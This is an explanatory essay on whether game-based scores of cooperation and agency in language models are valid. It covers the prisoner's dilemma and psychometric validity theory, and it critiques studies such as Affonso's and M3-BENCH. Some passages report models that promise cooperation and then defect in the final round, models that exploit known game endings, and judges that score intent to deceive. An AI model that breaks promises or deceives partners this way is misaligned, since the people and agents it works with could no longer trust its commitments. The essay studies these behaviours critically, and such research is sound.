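# Validating measures of agency and cooperation in language models

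## The games, the scores and the meaning of validity

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies increasingly run them as agents that work alongside people and one another, so it matters how cooperative a model is and how strongly it pursues goals. Researchers can't measure either tendency directly, so they have models play games borrowed from economics and count the choices the models make. They present the counts as a profile, a set of scores from several games or tasks that is read as a description of one model's tendencies. In related work, researchers score agency, the degree to which goals organise a system's behaviour. Whether such a profile describes more than the games that produced it is a question of validity, which psychologists have debated for their own tests since the 1950s.

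### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known of these games dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) retells. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can stay silent or confess. Whatever the other does, confessing gets a suspect a lighter sentence, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" (with the other prisoner) and confessing "defecting". With points in place of prison terms, the game might look like this, the row player's points coming first in each cell:

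| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row earns more by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for Column. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Other payoffs give the same result if they keep the same order, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect alone (5), the reward for joint cooperation (3), the punishment for joint defection (1) and the payoff of the lone cooperator (0).

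An outcome is Pareto optimal when no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because both players would score 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The other three outcomes are Pareto optimal, including the two in which one player scores 5 and the other 0, because any change from those would lower the score of the player with 5. A Pareto optimal outcome therefore need not be fair or cooperative.

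The analysis also assumes that the payoffs in the table represent what the player cares about, which is easy to miss when the player is a language model. Laboratory volunteers are usually paid for the points they earn. A model reads a description of points and may or may not treat them as something to gain. If its training has disposed it to give agreeable answers, it is in effect playing a game with different payoffs.

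### Repeated play and public goods

Repeating the game changes the reasoning. Suppose both players know there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, cooperating can't affect any later round, so both defect. Since both will defect in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People rarely play this way. In long games of fixed length, they behave much as they do when the end is uncertain, except in the final few rounds.

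Cooperation can earn a player more points than defection when the end of the game is uncertain. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability $p$, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, or $3/(1-p)$ in expectation. Defecting from the start earns 5 points and then 1 in each later round, or $5 + p/(1-p)$ in expectation. Cooperation does at least as well whenever $p$ is one half or more, so a wholly selfish player would cooperate under those conditions. More generally, the folk theorem shows that when the future matters enough, the repeated game has Nash equilibria with any share of mutual cooperation from none to all. Theory therefore doesn't give a single cooperation rate that a rational player should show.

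A player's cooperation rate also depends on its partner. Tit for tat, the rule that won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the early 1980s, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, the same rule therefore cooperates 100% of the time with a partner who always cooperates and 10% of the time with one who always defects. Its success depended on the other players too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tit for tat finished fourteenth of fifty in a later tournament that closely copied Axelrod's.

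The public goods game extends the problem to groups. In the version that *Conducting interactive experiments online* describes, each of four players receives 20 points and decides how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and shares it equally, whoever paid in. A contributed point therefore returns 0.4 to its owner and 1.6 to the group. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* gives the general payoff, where $\omega$ is the starting sum, $x_i$ is player $i$'s contribution and $\beta$ is the return to each member per point contributed:

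$$\pi_i = \omega - x_i + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j$$

The dilemma exists when $\beta$ is below 1 but $N\beta$ is above 1. With the four-player numbers, everyone ends with 32 points if all contribute everything and with 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider gets 44 and the others get 24 each. Contributing nothing is the Nash equilibrium, even though the group's total is largest when everyone contributes everything. Players can contribute any amount, so the score is graded, usually as the share of the starting sum that a player contributes.

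### From a prompt to a prediction

Suppose a researcher has a model play ten games of ten rounds each, and it picks "cooperate" in 70 of the 100 rounds. She reports a cooperation rate of 70% and describes the model as fairly cooperative. A company reads her paper and expects the model to share what it finds with other agents on a software project. This reasoning goes from a prompt to a choice, from the choices to a score, from the score to a named property, and from the property to behaviour in a different setting, and each step needs its own support.

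Treating a model's output as its choice in a game assumes that the model understood the rules and responded to them. It might instead have misread which payoff belonged to which player, or recognised a textbook puzzle and reproduced the usual discussion of it. The program that extracts the answer from a long reply might also have picked out the wrong word.

Averaging a model's choices can hide patterns that matter. In ten games of ten rounds, a model that cooperates for the first seven rounds of every game and defects in the last three scores 70%. A model that cooperates throughout seven games and defects throughout the other three gets the same score. So does a model that cooperates at random with 70% probability, on average. The first pattern looks like planning for a known end, and the second perhaps like a reaction to three hostile partners. The standard error of the score also depends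 on whether the choices are independent. If all 100 are, it is about 4.6 percentage points. If the model in effect settles on a course at the start of each game, the researcher has only ten observations, and the standard error is about 14.5 points.

Calling the model "cooperative" goes beyond the count, because in everyday use the word suggests some regard for the partner. The same 70% could come from self-interest in a game likely to continue, from a preference for the word "cooperate" as a label, or from a guess about which answer the researcher would approve of. All of these explanations fit the game already played, but they lead to different predictions about the next one.

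The software project has no payoff table or pair of labelled options, and the other agents may have the same goal as the model. Expecting the 70% to carry over assumes that one tendency governs both settings and that the model has the skill to identify which information the other agents need.

### What makes a score valid

Psychologists met this problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Cooperativeness fits this definition if it is extended from people to models. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. Cronbach and Meehl argued that the question of construct validity arises whenever researchers have no outside criterion or body of test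 content that they accept as fully adequate. An employer who only wants a test to predict typing speed can check that its scores correlate with typing speed, but there is no comparable criterion for how cooperative a model is.

In their worked example, a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. Using the score to predict sweating requires no interpretation. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires further evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The score also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Those last two results provide much of the evidence against the ambition explanation, because a measure of ambition should correlate with both.

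Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the expected relations around a construct, and they required an explicit chain of inference from the network to things people can observe. They also noted that a test can be valid for one reader and not for another. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and a second includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may persuade only the second. The same problem arises with "cooperativeness". If a model plays tit for tat, a researcher who means unconditional generosity should count its retaliation as uncooperative, while one who means dependable reciprocity should count it as cooperative.

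Forty years later, Samuel Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning people give to scores, not of the test itself. So nobody can certify the prisoner's dilemma as a valid instrument once and for all. Its scores may support the statement "this model rarely exploits an anonymous partner in a two-option game" without supporting "this model is a good colleague".

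He named two ways for an interpretation to fail. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when the test is too narrow. A two-option game, for example, leaves out sharing information, dividing up work and keeping promises, all of which people ordinarily count as cooperation. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when something other than the construct affects the score. It can make the task harder, as when a weak reader struggles with a long rulebook, or easier, as when some candidates already know the passage used in a reading test. A language model whose training text included the prisoner's dilemma is in the same position as those candidates.

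Reliability requires only that repeated measurements of the same model agree. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity on one scale, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. Getting the same answer from a model a hundred times shows only that the measurement is reliable, since a model that always picks the option printed first would also give the same answer every time.

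Construct validity has a convergent and a discriminant part. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct, such as a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not simply reflect something else. An old data set in Campbell and Fiske shows why researchers need both. When schoolchildren rated one another, ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The method of measurement had affected the scores far more than the trait had. Scores from two games could likewise agree because the model was given both games in the same template and answer format, rather than because the games measure the same construct.

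When a test of a language model is meant to measure something else, general ability is the factor most likely to distort the score. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capabilities" researchers extract from many benchmark scores by standard statistical methods are often stand-ins for model size. A cooperation score that rises and falls with size might likewise reflect how well models follow instructions. Larger models might also really be more cooperative, so a correlation with size is a reason to investigate but does not show which explanation is right.

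External validity is how far a result holds for other tasks, partners, rules and models, and in real use. For Messick, how far a score's meaning holds across groups and settings was a question that always needed empirical testing. Even if we had good evidence that a score measures cooperativeness toward strangers in anonymous games, we would not know how the model behaves with a familiar partner or when the players can talk before the game.

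### Capability, propensity and the missing answer key

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. Most model testing concerns capability, where more is better and an answer key exists. The standard statistical method, item response theory, gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$. It sets the chance of success at $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and $a$ is its steepness, so the chance of success always rises with ability.

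Propensities break this pattern, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out, because too much of a tendency can do as much harm as too little. They replace the single difficulty with an interval from $b_l$ to $b_u$ and multiply two curves:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

The factor $A$ scales the peak to 1. Success is likely when the model's tendency falls inside the interval and unlikely on either side. Suppose a model is biased towards red and must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, a slight bias is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias is enough. The model's position on the scale is the value of $\theta$ that best explains its successes and failures across many such items. *A Battery for AI Propensity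 Measurement* (2026) applies the method to other traits drawn from psychometric research.

The method needs a right answer for every item, and here the task supplies one, which is to get the most money. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has no right answer. Defection is the equilibrium choice, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, and the payoff table doesn't determine which consideration should take priority. An experimenter can create a right answer by instructing the model to maximise its own points, but then the game tests whether the model can follow the instruction. The choice is informative about the model's propensity when the model is free to decide which consideration matters more, and that freedom also means there is no right answer to score against.

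*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adopts the linguists' distinction between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, its expression on one occasion. The two are hard to separate in practice. A model may fail a test because it cannot produce the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the capacity. Cooperative results also need checking, because if a model cannot work out that defecting has a payoff of 5, its cooperation is little evidence of what it does when tempted.

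Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also object to single summary rates, the form in which researchers usually report propensities. Such a rate depends on the mixture of situations in the test, and it confuses tendency with ability when those situations vary in difficulty. Both complaints apply to a cooperation rate. Their evidence for the alternative is encouraging but slight. They trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right, first from the abilities each question demands and then also from the propensities it demands. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, adding the propensity demands improved the classifier's score by an average of 0.019 on benchmarks outside the training data, and by a negligible 0.0015 on new questions from benchmarks used in training. Since the added information described the questions, the gain shows that propensities help to explain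 errors, but not that a model's measured propensity holds in new settings.

Economists who estimate the monetary value of clean rivers have long had no true value to compare survey answers against, so they check whether the answers change with the factors that should affect them. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applied this approach to six language models, each advising a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given annual tax. Support should fall as the tax rises. In the first round of tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000. When asked instead for the highest acceptable tax, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650. The two newest models passed every check of this kind that the study could score, but their answers implied values roughly four and six times those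 of human respondents.

Alexander and Kling stress that passing shows that answers are coherent, not that they are correct. A model could pass by applying a well-learned rule of thumb. Still, the approach suits games. A score meant to reflect how a model weighs its own gain against its partner's should change when the temptation payoff grows and stay the same when only the names of the options change.

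### How language model benchmarks handle validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey of current practice. It began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these for relevance and cut them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. The reviewers used a codebook to record the phenomenon each benchmark claimed to measure, the task, the scoring and the claims. A second reading of 46 papers gave a mean agreement of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is moderate, so small differences between the survey's percentages deserve little weight.

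Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, though about half of the definitions concerned contested notions such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Roughly a third compared their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, and a similar share included a human baseline. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The reviewers selected papers about capabilities, so these figures describe the wider field rather than game studies in particular. Game studies are harder to validate because they lack the answer key that most of the reviewed benchmarks had.

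Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of eight recommendations, most of which also apply to tests of cooperation. They recommend defining the phenomenon, which matters more for cooperation than for arithmetic. They also recommend measuring its components separately, which would mean scoring generosity, reciprocity and trust individually before adding up the scores. To measure only the phenomenon, researchers would need to check that the model understands the payoffs and test the program that reads its answers. A representative set of tasks would vary the wording and use games that cover the kinds of cooperation in the definition, rather than just the two or three best-known games, which are convenient. The statistical advice also applies, but the analysis would need to account for the dependence between rounds within a game.

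Error analysis has to be adapted, because a game without an answer key has no errors in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent is to read the replies in which a model misstates the payoffs or gives a reason that contradicts its choice, and to check how much of the score those replies account for. The eighth recommendation, to justify the steps from definition to task to claim, applies unchanged.

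The two remaining checklist items, on reused material and on contamination (test content that was in a model's training data), are especially relevant to these games. The prisoner's dilemma is more than seventy years old, and a Google Scholar search for its name in 2025 returned 62,000 results. There are no answers to leak, but the standard payoffs, the story and the commentary have all been published. The checklist's remedy is a reserve of unpublished items, which here would be new stories and payoffs with the same structure. A researcher could then test whether the model plays these the same way as the familiar version.

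## How game play becomes a cooperation profile

A researcher measures a model's cooperation rate by choosing games, writing prompts, finding opponents, setting the number of rounds, reading the replies and averaging the choices. Each step can change the rate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven companies play 38 games, which produced 826,990 decisions. The models performed similarly in games of coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso calls these differences "strategic personalities" and finds that the company behind a model predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does.

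### Choosing the games

Kumar and colleagues built a profile from six games. Affonso's 38 games fall into eight categories, but the cooperation rate comes from only one, which has ten games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. The other three are a game about a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, one about a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and the El Farol bar problem, in which going to the bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of the players go.

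How the games are sorted into categories also affects the score. In the stag hunt, two players get the largest prize only if both choose the stag, but either can take a smaller prize without the other's help. Choosing the stag counts here as coordination, though it could reasonably count as cooperation, and sending money to a stranger counts as trust. Moving either game into the cooperation category would change the cooperation rates even if the models behaved the same.

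Payoffs also affect what a cooperation rate means. A "harsh" version of the prisoner's dilemma raises the temptation payoff from 5 to 7. Two players who take turns exploiting each other then have a cooperation rate of 50% but average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get from constant cooperation. In the shared-resource game, players keep what they take as long as the total is 70 units or less. If they take exactly 70 between them, they get the largest possible total and nobody gains by changing their own harvest, so these payoffs create no conflict between self-interest and the group. Affonso nevertheless gives a harvest well below 70 as the social optimum. A player could therefore look uncooperative for taking a fair share that harms nobody.

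The average doesn't weight the ten games equally. The study had 13 fixed opponents for the prisoner's dilemma but only three generic ones for every game, so prisoner's dilemmas probably supplied most of the data for any model that met only fixed opponents. El Farol may be missing from the average, since it lasted twenty rounds and the published counts exactly match ten-round games.

### Writing the prompt

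In each prompt, Affonso describes the rules and payoffs in words, lists the earlier rounds and asks the model for a choice. Neutral letters such as J and F replace "cooperate" and "defect". The program picks each pair of letters at random from six pairs and shuffles the order of the letters, so that a preference for one letter or for the first option isn't mistaken for cooperativeness. A supplementary note suggests that the letter for cooperation could also change between rounds. If it did, the list of past moves would mislead the model unless the program converted the old letters to the new ones.

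Models can recognise the game even when its options are labelled with neutral letters. The sample prompt contains neither "defect" nor "cooperate", but in the study's sample replies, GPT-5 Nano calls defection the dominant strategy, meaning the option that has the higher payoff whatever the other player does, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes that it will cooperate.

A designer can also assign the model an identity. *FAIRGAME* (2025) describes a software framework that lets the designer give each agent a personality, a language and a cultural orientation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports ten-round games between agents instructed to be cooperative or selfish. With all three models, selfish pairs settled on matching moves almost at once, while pairs of cooperative Claude 3.5 Haiku agents kept making different choices for longer. A cooperation rate from such a game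 therefore describes the model and its instructions together.

Affonso gave the models no standing instructions, and planned versions with cover stories, explicit goals and personalities but did not run them at scale. The cooperation rates therefore describe play under one abstract wording. Extended reasoning, another setting the designer controls, made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, which cooperated 39.3% of the time with it and 39.8% without.

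### Choosing the opponents

Sixteen of the 25 models, mostly cheaper ones, played against one another, copies of themselves and a set of fixed rules, with five trials planned for each combination. A trial is one complete play of a game against one opponent. The other nine, which Affonso calls frontier models, cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial and played only against the fixed rules, with one trial for each combination of game and rule. The rules included always cooperating, always defecting, tit for tat and grim trigger, which defects in every round after the opponent's first defection.

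To see why this matters, take two conditional cooperation rates, which describe how often a model cooperates after its opponent has cooperated and after its opponent has defected. For Claude Opus 4.6 they are 92.8% and 4.5%. If $q$ is the share of opponent moves that are cooperative, the model's overall rate is

$$r = 0.928q + 0.045(1 - q)$$

The model's overall cooperation rate is about 75% when opponents cooperate 80% of the time and about 22% when they cooperate 20% of the time, even though it responds to each type of move the same way in both cases.

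The published counts show what $q$ was. Of the 648 opponent moves that Claude Opus 4.6 could respond to, 469 were cooperative, or 72%. The formula then gives 68% for rounds two to ten. The first round has no previous move to respond to, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in it every time, which brings the average to the reported 71.5%, give or take rounding. The same calculation is possible for every model:

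| Model | Opponents | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Opponents' cooperative moves | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Rules only | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Rules only | 72.2% | 1.5% | 68% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Rules and models | 83.6% | 0.3% | 62% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Rules and models | 67.2% | 18.3% | 56% | 50.3% |
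| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rules and models | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% | 39.8% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Rules and models | 14.3% | 22.2% | 37% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Rules and models | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 respond to cooperation almost identically, but their overall cooperation rates differ by more than ten percentage points. GPT-4o Mini cooperates more often with opponents who have just defected, and its opponents were also somewhat more cooperative.

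A model's own moves partly determine the value of $q$ it faces, because many opponents respond to them. The 13 opponent rules for the prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in about 72% of their moves against a model that always cooperated, and in a little over a third against one that always defected. Most of the rules reward cooperation, so they favour models that start by cooperating and then reciprocate. Replacing some of these rules with unconditional defectors would sharply lower Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate but barely affect GPT-5 Nano's.

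A model's assumptions about its opponent can also affect how much it cooperates. Za, Panos and Cuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models to study why models seem to treat copies of themselves differently. They found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. A prompt that says only "another player" leaves the model to infer whether the two players' choices are correlated.

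### Setting the number of rounds

Affonso's prompt specifies that the game will last ten rounds, so the model can identify the round after which its opponent can't retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth rounds. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6's barely changed, from 55.6% to 56.9%. These data can't establish whether Claude's steady rate reflects a commitment to cooperation or a failure to reason backwards from the last round.

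The final-round figure of about 57% needs the same care as the overall rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 usually returns its opponent's last move. Its tenth-round rate therefore largely reflects how many opponents cooperated in the ninth. The change between the two rounds is better evidence about the endgame than the tenth-round rate alone. Not every Claude frontier model held steady, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 60.9% to 32.2%.

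Affonso names three types of endgame play. "Terminal cooperators" still cooperate more than half the time in round ten, "strategic exploiters" fall from above 50% in round nine to below 10% in round ten, and unconditional defectors stay below 20% throughout. GPT-4.1's cooperation collapsed in the last round much as Gemini 3 Pro's did, and it falls outside the definition of a strategic exploiter only because its ninth-round rate was 47.1%. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* also found that models stopped cooperating near the end of ten-round games.

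The length of the game determines how much such a collapse affects the average. A player that defects only in the last round cooperates 90% of the time over ten rounds but 80% over five. A designer can also remove the known ending. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes tournaments by researchers at King's College London and Oxford in which the models knew only the probability that the game would end. A model that exploits known endings might look dependable in such a game.

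### Reading and averaging the choices

Affonso's program records a choice by searching the reply for one of the option letters. Fewer than 1% of replies had no recognisable letter, and those trials did not count. That figure excludes misread replies, because if a reply mentions both letters and the program picks the wrong one, it still records that letter as the choice. Public goods games need a further rule to classify a contribution of 0 to 10 tokens as cooperative or uncooperative.

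The averages also don't show how much play varied. Claude Opus 4.6's average of 71.5% comes from 72 trials with a standard deviation of 33.6 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 63.8% to 79.3%. Much of the variation presumably comes from the opponents, which ranged from unconditional cooperators to unconditional defectors. One trial per combination is too few to separate the opponents' effect from the model's own inconsistency.

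The models also played unequal numbers of cooperation games. A complete set of trials would have given every frontier model the same number, but the totals range from 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The other sixteen models played between 262 and 616 games each. Even models in the same part of the study therefore did not face exactly the same mix of games and opponents.

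### Turning responses into types

Affonso uses the two conditional rates to sort models into types, four of which the main text describes. Strict reciprocators, such as Claude Opus 4.6, cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. Grudge-holders, such as Gemini 3 Flash, also exceed 60% after cooperation but stay below 3% after defection. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, rarely cooperate in either case. LLaMA 3.3 70B is the only anti-reciprocator, meaning that it cooperates more after defection than after cooperation. The supplement adds moderate and weak reciprocators for the models in between.

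These types separate models that respond to their opponents from models that don't, which a single rate cannot do. But the word "grudge" goes beyond the evidence. Tit for tat always cooperates after its opponent cooperates and never after its opponent defects, so it would count as a grudge-holder under these definitions, even though it forgives as soon as its opponent cooperates again. To detect a grudge, a researcher has to look at what the model does after an opponent defects and then returns to cooperation.

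The boundaries between categories are also fragile. GPT-4.1 meets the definition of a grudge-holder, with a 1.5% cooperation rate after defection, but the published table lists it as a strict reciprocator. Gemini 3 Pro qualifies as a grudge-holder with about five cooperative moves in 181, and a sixth would have put it over the limit. LLaMA's odd pattern may come partly from pooling the games. If it cooperated more in games where its opponents happened to defect more, the combined figures could look anti-reciprocal even if its play in each game did not.

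### Comparing companies and generations

GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 do differ in how they play these games. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated, so no plausible mixture of opponents would bring its cooperation rate near that of Claude Opus 4.6. The data also support Affonso's broader contrast, that models vary far more in cooperation than in coordination or strategic depth. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, while the published rates give about 0.51 for cooperation.

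The headline 48-fold difference is much less reliable. Its denominator is close to zero, so the ratio ranges from about 38 to 72 across GPT-5 Nano's confidence interval of 1.0% to 1.9%. It also compares a model that played only against fixed rules with one that played against other models as well. If both had faced opponents who cooperated 31% of the time, as GPT-5 Nano's did, the conditional rates would predict that after the first round Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate about 32% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.3%, a ratio of roughly 24.

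The same mismatch affects comparisons within companies. The two Claude Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and the four frontier Claude models about 70%, which Affonso takes as a sign that cooperation may grow with capacity. But the Haiku models were in the group that played other models. After the first round, the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 was about 32 points. It would shrink to about 17 points if Haiku had faced Opus's opponents, and to about 12 if Opus had faced Haiku's. These estimates are rough because they assume that neither model would respond differently to new opponents and ignore each model's own influence on them. Still, much of the apparent effect of capacity may come from the study's design.

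Comparisons between companies are safer among the nine frontier models, which all met fixed criteria. The four Claude models scored between 69.0% and 71.5%, the three OpenAI models between 23.0% and 53.7%, and the two Google models 35.7% and 56.2%. Claude had no such lead among the other sixteen models, where Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash all cooperated more than the Haiku models. The Claude models also grouped together in an analysis of the words in the models' explanations. When they were excluded, models from different companies differed in wording no more, on average, than models from the same company. These results fit a distinctive style in Anthropic's frontier models better than a general rule that the company determines how much a model cooperates.

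Affonso also reports that cooperation drifts between generations, falling 33-fold at OpenAI, but that figure compares a "mini" model, GPT-4o Mini (50.3%), with a smaller "nano" model, GPT-5 Nano (1.5%). Among the minis alone, the rate fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then to 6.3%, an eightfold drop that is still very large. Affonso warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would find that the new model defects 33 times as often, but the defection rate slightly less than doubled, from 49.7% to 93.7%. Cooperation rates show no steady decline in OpenAI's full-size models, at 53.7% for GPT-4.1, 23.0% for GPT-5.3 and 48.4% for GPT-5.4.

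The cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8% over three generations. All three were in the group that played other models, which makes this one of the better-supported trends. It did not extend to the larger models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.7%. The direction of change is therefore hard to predict, so anyone who relies on a model's cooperation rate should measure it again when the version changes.

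### Adding reasons and messages

A profile can include a model's explanations and messages as well as its moves. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games, from a single prisoner's dilemma to hidden-role games such as Werewolf. In each round, a model returns an action and a short explanation, and in some conditions it also sends a message to the other players. Fixed formulas score the actions. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scores the explanations for qualities such as concern for others, self-interest and intent to deceive. It also sorts each message into one of 15 types, including promises and threats, and rates how clear and credible the message is.

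In one of their cases, Kimi-K2-Thinking played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.1, cooperating in the first nine and defecting in the last, for a cooperation rate of 90%. The round-by-round record is enough to reveal the final defection, but the model's explanations changed earlier. The judge's score for self-interest was 34 out of 100 in rounds one to three, 63 in rounds four to nine, while the model was still cooperating, and 94 in round ten. The score for the strength of its commitments to its partner fell from 79 to 55 to 22 over the same rounds. If this pattern held across many games, the explanations could give warning of a defection before it happened.

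Researchers can also use messages to check whether a player keeps its promises. In a sample report from Xie and colleagues, an agent writes in round nine that it will cooperate to the end, then defects in round ten. A cooperation rate would count that defection the same as one that broke no promise. The benchmark also defines forgiveness as cooperation with a partner who has defected and then returned to cooperation, which is the evidence needed to distinguish tit for tat from permanent retaliation.

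The prompt makes the explanations harder to interpret. It names the game, labels the moves C and D, tells the model to maximise its own total payoff, and then asks it to explain why its action does so. A high score for self-interest may therefore show only that the model followed its instructions. The scoring also conflicts with the prompt, because it penalises defection in the last two rounds, where defection earns the most points.

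Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a stated reason may not match the computation that produced the choice, and they claim only to measure stated reasoning. The judge was one of the 11 models tested, although Xie and colleagues found no significant sign that it favoured models from its own company. The human participants also have reasoning scores, but the list of data collected from them includes only moves and messages, not written explanations, so it is unclear what those scores are based on.

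The published formula for the behaviour score in a single prisoner's dilemma averages four numbers, two of which are the cooperation rate and the rate of mutual cooperation. A player that always defects gets zero on both, so its score cannot exceed 50 out of 100, but the published table lists its score as 61. The scores must therefore come from some other calculation, and small differences between models on this scale are hard to interpret.

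The most common finding in the benchmark is a gap between reasoning and communication. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 pro scored 96 for its explanations and 79 for its messages, and in simplified poker it scored 92 and 60. Xie and colleagues propose testing whether mismatches between actions, explanations and messages predict observable events, such as broken promises and last-round defections. They describe the procedure and the statistics to use but publish no results.

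## How agency is defined and measured

Researchers can count cooperative choices because one option in the game is labelled cooperative, but to measure agency they must first decide which goal to look for, and some goal will fit whatever the system does. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°. An observer can describe this as the thermostat's goal, just as they can say a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. The paper also cites a classic result about inferring goals from behaviour. A system that values every outcome equally has no reason to prefer one action to another, so any behaviour is consistent with those values.

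A language model's behavior is harder to interpret than an animal's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's drives, so an observer can work out its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. A model that defects in the prisoner's dilemma might want points for itself, or it might want to help its partner and have misread the payoffs.

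Researchers have responded by comparing a goal-based explanation of behaviour with some alternative. Their measures differ mainly in the alternative they choose.

### Goals or reflexes

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) distinguishes two ways of describing a system. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs ("if the room is cold, start heating"), while an "agent" chooses outputs that serve a goal ("keep the room near 20°"). Both descriptions suit a thermostat about equally well. Physics predicts a falling stone's motion better than any goal does. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the goal of winning at Go describes its behaviour simply.

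Let $M_g$ be the weighted average probability that the goal-based explanations give to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ the same average for the reflex explanations. If the observer starts with no preference between the two, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

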